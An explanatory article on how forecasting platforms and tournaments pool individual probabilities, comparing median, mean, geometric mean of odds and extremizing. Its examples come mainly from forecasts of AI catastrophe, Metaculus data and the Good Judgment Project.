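# How forecasting platforms and tournaments combine forecasts about AI

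## The pooling rules and the arguments for each

A forecasting platform is a website where people post probabilities for future events and revise them as news comes in. Metaculus, for example, hosts many questions about AI. A forecasting tournament collects forecasts on a fixed set of questions over a fixed period, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in 2022 for threats to human survival. Both produce dozens or hundreds of forecasts per question. The organiser combines these using a procedure called a pooling rule and publishes the result, called the aggregate. A single number is easier to use than hundreds, and it is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasters because their errors partly cancel.

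The choice of pooling rule can change a published forecast of AI catastrophe more than tenfold, because two forecasters' estimates can differ by a factor of a thousand. On most other questions, the choice makes little difference.

### Four rules and one example

Suppose five people forecast an AI catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 5% and 30%.

The median is the middle forecast when the forecasts are sorted, here 0.5%. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n, here 7.1%.

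The geometric mean of odds takes a little more work. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, o = p/(1 − p), so 30% becomes 0.43 and 0.01% becomes roughly 0.0001. The rule multiplies the n forecasters' odds together, takes the n-th root, and turns the result back into a probability:

G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), aggregate = G/(1 + G)

For the five forecasters, the geometric mean of the odds, G, is 0.00647, which gives an aggregate probability of about 0.64%. Many writers call this method "averaging log odds" because the logarithm of G is the ordinary average of the logarithms of the odds.

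Extremizing is an extra step after pooling that pushes the aggregate further from 50%, usually by raising its odds to a power d greater than 1. With d = 1.5, the 0.64% becomes about 0.05%. The usual argument for extremizing is that when people hold separate pieces of evidence, the combined evidence justifies more confidence than any of them has alone.

The rules differ most in what happens when one person changes their mind:

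| Rule | Forecasts as given | Lowest cut from 0.01% to 0.0001% | Highest raised from 30% to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Arithmetic mean | 7.12% | 7.12% | 13.12% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.64% | 0.26% | 0.82% |
| The same, extremized with d = 1.5 | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.08% |

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest forecast, which contributes 30 of the 35.61 percentage points in the sum. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both high and low forecasts. It responds to ratios, so cutting one forecast a hundredfold multiplies the pooled odds by the fifth root of 1/100, about 0.4, however small that forecast already was. The median stays the same when the highest or lowest forecast becomes more extreme, which helps when some forecasts are unreliable but is a weakness when the person with the extreme forecast knows something.

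The pooling rules differ little when forecasts are around 50%. Five forecasts of 35%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 75% have a median of 50%, an arithmetic mean of 52% and a geometric mean of odds of 52.4%. Log odds are nearly linear in probability through the middle of the range, so averaging on either scale gives nearly the same result. Near zero, the relationship curves sharply. One percentage point is a small step in log odds at 50%, but going from 1% to 0.01%, also a drop of about one percentage point, divides the odds by about a hundred.

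The forecasting researcher Jaime Sevilla simulated panels of ten forecasters to see how much the choice of pooling rule matters. When the individual forecasts lay roughly between 10% and 90%, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds typically differed by 0 to 3 percentage points. When they ranged from 0.7% to 99.2%, the gap was 0 to 18 points. The two rules can still give similar results when all the probabilities are low. Luisa Rodriguez once averaged four estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war, ranging from 0.39% to 2.21%. The arithmetic mean is 1.1% and the geometric mean of odds is about 0.84%, which few readers would treat as different answers. The rules give very different answers when forecasters disagree by orders of magnitude, which is common in forecasts of AI catastrophe.

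### The case for the geometric mean of odds

Sevilla is the best-known advocate of the geometric mean of odds as a default. The case for it rests partly on two large comparisons on resolved questions, in which it beat both the arithmetic mean and the median, and partly on arguments about how a pooling rule should behave.

An outsider who knows little about a topic might put an event at 10%, while an insider with privileged information puts it at 1 in 1,000. The arithmetic mean of their forecasts is about 5%. If the insider instead says 1 in 10,000, a much stronger claim, the arithmetic mean is still about 5%, because the outsider's vague forecast dominates the insider's precise one. The geometric mean of odds gives 1.04% in the first case and 0.33% in the second.

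Sevilla's other argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it has a desirable property called external Bayesianity. When everyone agrees on the strength of new evidence, the group gets the same result whether it pools its forecasts before or after updating on that evidence. Suppose the evidence is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, so each forecaster should multiply their odds by ten. With the geometric mean of odds, the five forecasters end at about 6.1% either way. With the arithmetic mean, pooling first gives 43% and updating first gives 24%.

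Defenders of the arithmetic mean have a good answer to this seemingly decisive objection, which is that the evidence also bears on how much weight each forecaster should get. If the evidence was certain to appear before a catastrophe and had a 10% chance of appearing otherwise, the forecaster at 30% gave it a 37% chance of appearing and the forecaster at 0.01% gave it a 10% chance. The first predicted the evidence better and should now carry 3.7 times the weight of the second. Reweighting all five forecasters this way and taking the weighted arithmetic mean of their updated forecasts gives 43%, exactly what pooling first gave. On this view, the inconsistency came from keeping the weights equal after the evidence had shown that some forecasts were better than others.

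A subtler consideration comes from how forecasts are scored. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over N questions:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ(p − x)², where x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not

A lower Brier score is better. The main alternative, the logarithmic score, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Eric Neyman, a computer scientist who studies forecast pooling, has pointed out that each score has a matching pooling rule, which guarantees the largest improvement over trusting a random expert. When two experts give 10% and 50%, trusting one at random has an expected Brier score of 0.53 if the event happens and 0.13 if it doesn't. Reporting the arithmetic mean, 30%, scores 0.49 and 0.09, an improvement of 0.04 either way, and no other forecast guarantees as much. Under the logarithmic score,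 the forecast with the largest guaranteed improvement is 25%, which comes from taking the geometric mean of the odds.

The lesson from Neyman's argument is more that choosing a pooling rule and choosing a score rest on the same judgement about whether the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters. The two forecasts get almost the same Brier score and have almost the same effect on an arithmetic mean, but they are very different for anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe. Neyman doesn't conclude that people should pick the pooling rule that matches their score.

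### The objections

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay that takes the opposite side, starts from the fact that probabilities must add to 1. Exactly one of A, B and C will happen. Three experts each give 50% to a different one of them and 25% to each of the others. By symmetry the pooled answer ought to be a third each, which is what the arithmetic mean delivers. The geometric mean of odds gives 32.5% each, and 2.6% of the probability has gone missing. (The median is worse, at 25% each.)

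The obvious fix is to rescale the three probabilities so that they sum to 1, but the aggregate for A then oddly depends on whether anyone also asked about B and C. This flaw is mostly harmless on a single yes-or-no question, because the geometric mean of odds always gives "yes" and "no" probabilities that sum to 1.

The same essay argues that an extreme forecast need not have strong evidence behind it. Suppose two experts forecast the result of twenty coin flips. One gives every possible sequence the same probability, about one in a million, and the other gives 10% to one particular sequence. The second expert is claiming to know something remarkable, even though the first expert's probabilities are more extreme. The insider example therefore depends heavily on the stipulation that the 1-in-1,000 forecaster is the insider. Log odds also have no lower limit, so one careless person can pull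 a geometric mean as close to zero as they like by entering a small enough probability. In a group of a hundred, one person can move an arithmetic mean by at most one percentage point.

Replies to the essay reversed that last point. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10, the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which is far too high. The geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million. But the tenth person is sometimes better informed, as when the ten estimate the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine reason from the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million, while the tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus, and says 1 in 10. The ten forecasts are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the forecasts can get both right.

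The philosopher Toby Ord objected to the geometric mean of odds because of the decisions it can lead to. Suppose one option is worth 10 for certain, and another is worth 500 with probability p and otherwise nothing. Two experts put p at 10% and 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth about 25, more than the certain 10. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1%, which makes it worth only about 5. If the second expert instead says 0.0000001%, the geometric mean of odds drops so far that the gamble isn't worth taking even with a prize a thousand times larger, although the first expert still gives it a one-in-ten chance. Ord found this crazy. If the second expert says exactly zero, the aggregate is also zero, and no prize is large enough to make the gamble worth taking.

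Ord also described a case where he preferred neither the arithmetic mean of the probabilities nor the geometric mean of odds. Suppose two experts give the same 10% and 0.1% as the yearly chance that an institution fails, and the goal is to estimate how long it will last. The arithmetic mean implies about 20 years and the geometric mean of odds about 100. Averaging the experts' own expected lifespans, 10 years and 1,000, gives 505, which Ord thought was better than either. So the right aggregate seems to depend on its intended use.

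Sevilla disagreed with that conclusion, arguing that a person should have one probability for an event and use it for every purpose. On this view, the spread of the forecasts matters because it shows how far that probability might move with new information. In the institution example, each year that the institution survives is evidence for the optimistic expert, so no fixed yearly rate could have described its chances of survival.

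### One right answer among several, or several pieces of evidence

Most of these examples fall into place once two situations are kept apart.

When the forecasts come from rival hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, probability theory gives the overall probability as the average of the forecasts, weighted by each hypothesis's probability. With equal weights, this is the arithmetic mean. Ord's gamble works this way if one expert is right and nobody knows which. For example, if a fair coin decides whether a second coin lands heads 99% of the time or 1% of the time, the chance that the second coin lands heads is 50%, the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean can't be right, because it gives 9.9% for heads and 9.9% for tails, and the two must add up to 100%.

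The geometric mean of odds also gives 50% in this example, because odds of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 cancel, so the example doesn't refute that rule, although it is often cited as if it did. The rule does fail when the two chances aren't symmetric around 50%. If a fair coin decides whether the chance of winning a game is 1% or 49%, the true chance is 25%, and a bet that pays $80 on a win and costs $20 on a loss is a good one. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, and anyone relying on it would turn the bet down.

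In the other situation, several people have each seen part of the evidence and each reports an all-things-considered view. None of these views is "the correct hypothesis", and averaging them as if one were discards information. A simulation posted in reply to *Average probabilities, not log odds* models this situation with a probability that starts at 50% and moves as news arrives until the question resolves. Each expert looks at it once, at a random moment, and reports what they see. Whoever looked last has the best forecast, but nobody knows who that was. Later forecasts tend to be more extreme, so a rule that gives extreme forecasts more weight does better. Averaging log odds does this, and it beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings.

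Even here, no average is right in general. If a proposition starts at 50% and two people with independent evidence each lower their forecast to 25%, the combined forecast should be 10%. If it starts at 10% and both raise their forecast to 25%, the combined forecast should be 50%. An average always stays within the range of its inputs, so only something like extremizing can produce these figures, and whoever applies it needs to know the starting probability to adjust in the right direction.

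Ord gave the most extreme example. A, B and C each get one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. A and B each look at their own card and put C's chance of winning at 50%, so neither of them holds the king. C must therefore have it, and the correct aggregate of the two 50% forecasts is 100%.

Neyman and Tim Roughgarden, in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), showed that pooling can be expected to work when the experts' information is substitutable, which roughly means that each further piece is worth less the more one already has. The card game fails this condition because its pieces of information are worth far more together than apart. Sevilla considers the condition reasonable and often met in practice.

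Forecasts of AI catastrophe share features of both situations. People who give 0.01% and people who give 30% have mostly read the same public arguments and disagree about how the world works, so their forecasts seem like rival hypotheses. But they have usually also heard the other side and made some allowance for it, as in the all-things-considered case.

### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

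In 2022 the choice of pooling rule became a practical question. The Future Fund, a grant-maker, offered prizes for essays that could change its mind. Its central estimate of the probability of catastrophe given advanced AI was 15%, and it considered 3% low enough to force a major change of direction. Alex Bates, a health economist, entered an essay with a headline estimate of 1.6%.

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* uses a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which catastrophe requires six things to happen in sequence. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for the probability of each step given the ones before. The average answers ranged from 57% to 97%, and the product of these averages is 18.7%. When asked directly for the overall risk, the same people gave an average of 23.2%.

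The lower figure came from a simulation. For each step, Bates drew one respondent's answer at random, then multiplied the six draws together, and repeated this 5,000 times. Because a single low draw makes the whole product low, about half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, while around 5% had a risk of 50% or more. The geometric mean of odds of the 5,000 products was 1.6%, and their arithmetic mean was 9.7%. Critics said the arithmetic mean should have been the headline figure.

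The critics rely on the two-coin argument. Bates described the simulated products as worlds that we might be living in, and someone who doesn't know which of several worlds they are in should average the probabilities. Bates replied that the data were really a survey of people, for which the geometric mean of odds is a respectable default, but admitted to only a weak preference for it. Bates also said that the spread of results was the point and that any single average was a distraction. This is a fair defence of the essay, but it does little to justify the 1.6% figure, because a funder deciding whether to bet has to use some probability. If the simulated products are possible worlds, as the essay describes them, that probability is 9.7%, well above the 3% threshold.

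Sevilla thought that the critics had fixed on the wrong fault. The simulation treats each person's six answers as unrelated, when someone who is pessimistic about one step tends to be pessimistic about the others. Imagine one respondent who gives 10% for every step and another who gives 99%. Their overall risks are one in a million and 94%, with an arithmetic mean of 47%. Shuffle their answers step by step, as the simulation does, and the arithmetic mean falls to 2.6%. Bates later reran the numbers with each person's answers kept together:

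| | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers shuffled between people | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| Each person's answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Both faults affect the result, but the pooling rule has the larger effect. Changing the rule multiplies the result by six or seven, while undoing the shuffle multiplies it by less than two. Sevilla's preferred method, pooling each person's overall risk by the geometric mean of odds, would have given 2.3%, still below the threshold.

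The result also depends on when the rule is applied. Using geometric means of odds on the same 42 questionnaires, Bates got 18.7% by pooling the answers to each step and then multiplying the averages, but 1.6% by multiplying the answers within each questionnaire and then pooling the products. The gap arises because most answers to the individual steps were above 50%, where the rule pushes the average up towards 100%, while most of the products were small, where it pushes the average down towards zero.

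Open Philanthropy, another grant-maker, later gave the essay a third prize of $25,000 in its AI Worldviews Contest.

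## Metaculus: the recency-weighted median and the retired Metaculus Prediction

Metaculus questions stay open for months or years, and people can add forecasts at any time, so some of the forecasts on a question are always out of date. Metaculus combines the forecasts by taking a median that gives newer ones more weight. It calls the result the Community Prediction and shows it at the top of the question page.

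### How the Community Prediction works

For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus keeps only each forecaster's latest forecast. It numbers these from oldest to newest, starting at 1, and gives forecast number n a weight of e^√n, where e is about 2.718. It then sorts the forecasts by probability and adds up their weights, starting from the lowest forecast, until the sum passes half of the total weight. The forecast at that point is the Community Prediction.

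With 100 forecasters, the oldest forecast has a weight of about 2.7 and the newest a weight of about 22,000. The newest 10 forecasts carry about 43% of the total weight, the newest 12 just under half, and the newest 13 just over half. The oldest 50 together carry less than 4%.

Recency weighting can matter a lot when forecasters disagree by orders of magnitude. The five forecasts of AI catastrophe from the previous section, 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 5% and 30%, have an ordinary median of 0.5%. Their recency-weighted median is 5% if they arrived in that order and 0.1% if they arrived in the opposite order.

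*Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* points out that the weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not on how much time has passed. If a busy question gets a hundred new forecasts in one afternoon, yesterday's forecasts have little influence. A two-year-old forecast can still carry the most weight on a quiet question if it is the newest. Reaffirming a forecast by entering the same number again also makes it count as new.

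Metaculus also removes stale forecasts. By default, it withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it. Forecasters get a reminder by email, and can change the percentage or withdraw a forecast themselves. A withdrawal can move the aggregate even if nobody has changed their mind. In a simplified example from Metaculus, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, so the median is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the median becomes 50%.

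Automatic withdrawal has little effect on the longest questions. Metaculus' main question about the arrival of general AI opened in 2020 and closes at the end of 2199, so 10% of its lifetime is about 18 years.

Metaculus also excludes bots from its aggregates by default, which may now make them less accurate. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, AI forecasters were only approaching the Community Prediction's accuracy in May 2026. Alexander (2026) reported in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that by November they equalled or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, including in the Metaculus Cup, one of the site's tournaments.

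Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens so that the first few forecasts don't anchor the rest. After that, people can see it before they forecast, so similar forecasts may partly reflect people following each other.

Metaculus sometimes groups several related yes-or-no questions on one page and takes a separate median for each. These medians may not add up to 100% even when exactly one of the outcomes must happen, as with the three experts in the previous section, whose medians were 25% each. Metaculus recommends its multiple-choice format for such cases because it requires the probabilities to sum to 100%.

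On questions about dates and quantities, each forecaster instead enters a whole probability distribution. Metaculus combines these into one distribution, using the same recency weights, and reports its median and quartiles. On a question about when general AI will arrive, the headline date is the point by which the combined distribution gives a 50% chance of arrival. Metaculus made its code open source when it rewrote the site in 2024 (Metaculus, 2025), so outsiders can inspect these calculations.

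### The Metaculus Prediction

From 2017, Metaculus ran a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with good track records, corrected for calibration, and extremized the result. If events that a forecaster puts at 80% happen only 70% of the time, the calibration correction treats their 80% as something closer to 70%. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* thought that Metaculus had never published the details.

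The track records were reputation scores. New forecasters started at −0.5, and each resolved question raised or lowered their score depending on how many points they had earned compared with others on that question. The scores therefore reflected participation as well as accuracy. Someone who joined a question late had little time to earn points and would usually lose reputation even if their forecast was good.

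Estimates of the Metaculus Prediction's advantage over the community median differed. One writer put it at 24% on yes-or-no questions from 2015 to 2021. A critic who checked the track record found that the Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score of 0.116 at resolution, against 0.121 for the median, a gain of about 4%. On questions from July 2018 onwards, the median was very slightly ahead, at 0.107 against 0.108.

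The 24% came from a different series, which Metaculus called its "postdiction". Metaculus applied its current algorithm to each old question after calibrating it on all the others, including some that resolved later. The postdiction's average logarithmic score was 0.519, compared with 0.419 for the community (higher is better). Nobody could have had those forecasts at the time, so the critic was right that the figure was misleading.

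For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports nearly equal Brier scores of 0.107 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.108 for the Community Prediction. One explanation for the Metaculus Prediction's shrinking advantage is that the community was underconfident in its early years. Extremizing corrected for that, but so did improvement among the forecasters.

The Metaculus Prediction compared more favorably with the Community Prediction well before a question resolved. A year ahead, on 334 questions, the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.111 and the Community Prediction scored 0.145. Most questions about advanced AI are long-range, so this comparison is more relevant to them. Metaculus nevertheless deprecated the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024, and its past values are now visible only in the Aggregation Explorer tool.

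### Tests on resolved questions

Metaculus data also offer a way to compare the pooling rules themselves. Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, applied several rules to 899 resolved yes-or-no questions, once with equal weights and once with Metaculus' recency weights. These are the Brier scores:

| Pooling rule | Equal weights | Recency weights |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
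| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Arithmetic mean, extremized | 0.127 | 0.112 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized | 0.126 | 0.111 |

Adding recency weights improved the three plain rules by 0.013 to 0.016, while switching from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of odds gained only 0.006 to 0.008. The arithmetic mean with recency weights therefore beat the best plain rule without them. Another comparison on 856 questions gave the same scores for the recency-weighted versions of the three rules, though the two samples probably overlap heavily.

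The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.111 in Sevilla's test, the same as the best rule in the table. But only 774 of the questions had a Metaculus Prediction, so its score is not strictly comparable with the others.

The extremized rules also had an unfair advantage, because Sevilla chose their exponents, between 1.5 and 1.6, for working best on these same questions. To avoid this, Sevilla used an exponent from Neyman and Roughgarden's theoretical work, which is about 1.73 for large groups. With that exponent and recency weights, the geometric mean of odds still scored 0.111.

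It did better still, at 0.106, when Sevilla extremized away from the base rate instead of away from 50%. About 36% of the questions had resolved "yes". If L is the average of the forecasters' log odds and L₀ is the log odds of the base rate, the adjusted log odds are:

L₀ + d × (L − L₀)

With d = 1.73, extremizing a pooled forecast of 40% away from 50% lowers it to 33%, but extremizing it away from 36% raises it to 43%. Sevilla admitted that the 36% base rate came from hindsight, although the rate seemed fairly stable over time. A catastrophe that has never happened has no past record from which to take a base rate.

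Recency weights of a fixed form reduce the influence of old forecasts when a burst of new ones arrives, even if nothing has happened in the world to justify it. *Kairosis* (Hassoun, Powell and MacKay, 2024) tried to infer from the forecasts themselves when the old ones had stopped being relevant.

Their method treats every point in the sequence of forecasts as a possible "change point", the last moment at which important news arrived. The initial probability of a change between any two consecutive forecasts is set at one in ten, which favours recent change points. For each candidate point, the method sorts the forecasts before and after it into five bins, from 0–20% up to 80–100%, and calculates how well two separate distributions explain the counts. Bayes' theorem then gives a probability for each change point. Each forecast's weight is the probability that it came after the last change,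 and the aggregate is the weighted median.

Hassoun and colleagues illustrated this with a 2017 question on whether Donald Trump would be president in 2019. Forecasts came in a flurry in early August and shifted upwards. By 10 October, the method gave forecasts made after the flurry weights of 0.8 to 1, and earlier ones weights below 0.25. If the forecasts had not shifted, the same flurry would have made much less difference.

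On 650 Metaculus questions, kairosis scored 0.137, better than the unweighted median's 0.143. Keeping only the newest 20% of forecasts also scored 0.143, and exponentially decaying weights did worse, at 0.151. The exponential weights were much steeper than Metaculus' own, so their result may not apply to Metaculus' recency weighting. They gave the newest ten forecasts about 65% of the weight, whereas Metaculus' e^√n weights would give them about 16% on a question with 893 forecasts, the average in the sample. Hassoun and colleagues didn't test the e^√n weights, so we don't know whether kairosis would beat the current Community Prediction.

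*Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, by a Metaculus employee, tested whether aggregating only the top forecasters would improve accuracy. For each question, it took the recency-weighted median of forecasts from the 5 to 30 forecasters who had the highest reputations beforehand. The top five did worse on average than everyone else combined. The top 30 beat the rest on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but no top group clearly beat the full crowd. Removing the forecasters with the worst reputations made the aggregate slightly less accurate.

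Part of the reason may be that a small group updates less often. Ten excellent forecasters who look at a question once can be more accurate than a crowd of 200 that day but less accurate over two years. The result also depends on reputation scores being a good measure of skill, which the author wasn't sure about. The Metaculus Prediction used the same scores to give better forecasters more weight without excluding anyone, and it beat the other methods in most comparisons. So track records are useful, even if selecting only a few forecasters is a poor way to use them.

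### The record on AI

Metaculus' forecasts about AI have been less accurate than its forecasts in general. In March 2023, *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reported a Brier score of 0.237 for the Community Prediction on AI questions, close to the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.168. Across all topics, the two scored nearly the same, at 0.126 and 0.120.

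Metaculus replied that the 0.237 came from a small subset of its AI questions. In its own review of 64 resolved yes-or-no questions, also from 2023, Metaculus found scores of 0.207 for the Community Prediction and 0.182 for the Metaculus Prediction. A later outside analysis, *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information*, found 0.210 for the Community Prediction on AI questions and 0.127 on all questions. Forecasting from the base rate of past AI questions would have scored 0.248.

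A score of 0.207 is better than chance but not impressive by itself, since someone who gave every event a 29% chance would score about the same if 29% of them happened. Metaculus defended the score by suggesting that AI questions may be harder. It also simulated outcomes for the 64 questions, assuming the Community Prediction was perfectly calibrated, and the score was worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations. The record is therefore compatible with good calibration, but 64 questions are too few to rule out fairly bad calibration.

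The results were better on 88 questions about dates and quantities. Metaculus scored these with the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier scores of all the yes-or-no forecasts of the form "the answer will be below x" that a distribution implies. The Community Prediction, the simpler aggregate, scored 0.096, slightly better than the Metaculus Prediction's 0.103. A flat distribution scored 0.172. According to one of the review's authors, the community had been overconfident on the questions where it did worst, and extremizing increased that overconfidence.

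All of these figures predate the recent acceleration in AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly all had underestimated it, superforecasters most of all. If forecasters share an error like this, taking the median or mean of their forecasts will not remove it.

Metaculus' best-known AI aggregate moved the wrong way for part of that time. In early 2025, the headline date for *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 4 April 2030, with quartiles of October 2026 and April 2038. By late October 2025, it had moved to June 2033. In early December 2026, it was back to almost the same date as in early 2025, at 15 April 2030.

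Some of the movement between these dates may come from a change in who was forecasting, rather than from the same people changing their minds and then changing them back. The number of forecasters rose from 1,499 to about 1,800 between the first two dates. Unless many of the newcomers later withdrew, the weights imply that by October 2025 forecasts made before they joined held less than 5% of the total weight. With 1,900 forecasters, the newest 59 or so hold half the weight.

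### Medians of very small risks

On 3 July 2019, the median forecast on Metaculus that humans would be extinct by 2100 was 1%, and the mean was 8%, according to a database of existential risk estimates (Aird 2020). The lower half of the forecasts were at or below 1%, so the upper half must have averaged at least 15% to bring the mean to 8%. Some forecasters therefore thought extinction very unlikely, while others thought it a serious possibility. The median alone doesn't show how far apart these groups were, because it would still have been 1% if everyone in the second group had said 2%.

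The gap is wider on a question about AI. Around January 2025, 44 people had answered Metaculus' *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*. The median was 1% and the mean was 19.1%, so the upper half of the forecasts averaged at least 37%, which the median alone doesn't show.

Later figures for the extinction question show the same spread. At around the same time, Metaculus' question *Will humans go extinct before 2100* had 1,285 forecasters, a median of 1%, and a range of 0.1% to 8%.

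Metaculus' two aggregates also gave very different estimates of catastrophic risk, although they were almost equally accurate on ordinary questions. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* compared several of the site's forecasts, including those from a series of linked questions about global catastrophes. Combining the Community Predictions in that series gave a 12.16% chance that the world population would fall by more than 95% by 2100, while combining the Metaculus Predictions gave 3.66%.

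The separate question on extinction stood at 0.3% at the time. This doesn't strictly contradict either figure, because a 95% fall would leave hundreds of millions of people alive. But different people answer different questions, so their answers need not agree. Forecasters also have little incentive to answer carefully. Feedback won't come for decades, and some users have joked about betting low on extinction because nobody will be around to collect if they are wrong. In June 2026, the combined forecast of 468 forecasters in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* was a 25% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurred, would be due to an AI failure.

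Another complaint is that a median gives forecasters no way to show how confident they are. *Metaculus and medians* quotes a forecaster who was sure that the cryptocurrency Tether was very unlikely to collapse in 2021. In a market, this person could have bet a large sum against a collapse, but on Metaculus they had one vote, the same as somebody guessing. The essay calls this especially unfortunate where the outliers matter most. On a 2022 question about monkeypox infections, the median was about 248,000, but the mean of the same pooled distribution was about 1.7 million, which may be the more useful number for someone planning a response to an epidemic.

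The essay also gives the case for the median. Some users enter nonsense, and a few of them can change a mean severalfold but mostly have little effect on a median. Giving outliers more influence is safe only if they lose a lot when they are wrong, and Metaculus doesn't take stakes. The Metaculus Prediction partly addressed the problem by giving more influence to people who had earned it on earlier questions, though not to a newcomer with inside knowledge. The essay's author agreed with a commenter that the mean would be a silly headline figure for the arrival date of general AI, because it depends so heavily on the far end of the distribution. The author simply suggested showing means beside medians on questions whose answers span orders of magnitude.

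Letting people stake more has not produced better forecasts so far either. On questions that appeared on both sites, Metaculus's Community Prediction was more accurate on average than Manifold, a play-money prediction market where confident users can bet as much as they have.

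## Good Judgment: combining superforecasters' forecasts

The Good Judgment Project chose its forecasters carefully and gave the better ones more influence, whereas Metaculus accepts forecasts from anyone, and its main aggregate has not used track records since it retired the Metaculus Prediction. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the project, which competed in a tournament that the US intelligence agency IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015. University teams each recruited forecasters, asked them the same questions about world politics as the other teams, and submitted one probability per question.

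### How the project made its official forecasts

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years, which covered 199 questions. The project began with 2,246 volunteers. After a year it took 60 of the most accurate, about the top 2%, called them superforecasters, and put them in five teams of twelve whose members could share information and criticise each other's reasoning.

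The tournament's Brier score added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so it ran from 0 to 2, and a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scored 0.5. In the last week of a question, superforecasters averaged 0.07, compared with 0.16 for ordinary teams and 0.26 for untrained people working alone. Superforecasters also made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams.

According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project's best algorithm gave more weight to forecasters with better records and to those who updated more often. It also discounted older forecasts and extremized the result by an amount that depended on how diverse and how skilled the forecasters were.

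The project won easily. Kokotajlo (2019) reports that it beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, apparently measured by Brier score. It also beat a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 25 to 30%.

These margins don't show how much extremizing contributed, because the algorithm also relied on better forecasters and newer forecasts. AI Impacts notes that the algorithm helped ordinary forecasters most and superforecasters little, and that one superforecaster beat it in the second year. Much of the gain may therefore have come from choosing better forecasters.

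### What Good Judgment Inc. discloses

Good Judgment Inc., the project's commercial successor, sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and companies. A company vice president told Gossett (2020) that about 40 superforecasters work on each question, and that in-house algorithms combine their forecasts and update the result daily (*How the Good Judgment Project's Superforecasters Use Data to Make Predictions*). Hatch, the chief executive, says in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that candidates must answer at least 100 questions on the company's public site before it will consider them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls discussion and updating essential to the process.

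These accounts all omit the weights, the rate at which old forecasts lose influence, the exponent, and whether the company still extremizes. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* mentions "advanced aggregation" without explaining it. The published forecasts don't show whether the company extremizes either. In September 2025 the superforecasters' forecast of a cut in US interest rates stayed at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. Extremizing could produce that figure, but so could a plain median if most of the forecasters were at 100%.

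### Why an average can be underconfident

Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, proved that even when every forecaster is well calibrated, if they disagree, any weighted average of two or more of their forecasts is underconfident, meaning it stays too close to the base rate.

Well-informed forecasts vary more than poorly informed ones. A forecaster who knows only how often it rains gives the same probability of rain every day, while one with good information gives high probabilities on some days and low ones on others. An aggregate that used everyone's information should vary at least as much as the best-informed forecaster's probabilities, but averaging reduces variation, and taking the median tends to as well.

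Suppose three people start at 50% and each independently finds evidence that raises their forecast to 90%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by nine, so together the three pieces give odds of 729 to 1, or a probability of 99.9%. Averaging the three forecasts gives only 90%. But if all three people had read the same report, 90% would be correct, because the evidence should count only once.

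In this example the right exponent is 3 when the evidence is separate and 1 when it is shared. Real groups usually fall somewhere in between. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* uses a statistical model to show how the best amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps.

Members of teams that exchange articles and arguments share more evidence, so their aggregate forecasts need less extremizing. This may be why the algorithm improved superforecasters' aggregate forecasts only a little, though they may also have had less room to improve.

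*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* gives another reason why averages can be underconfident. Someone who should say 98% can err upwards by at most two points but downwards by up to 98, so random errors pull the arithmetic mean towards 50%. The median doesn't have this problem, and arguably neither does the average of log odds. An exponent that works well on arithmetic means may therefore be too large for medians.

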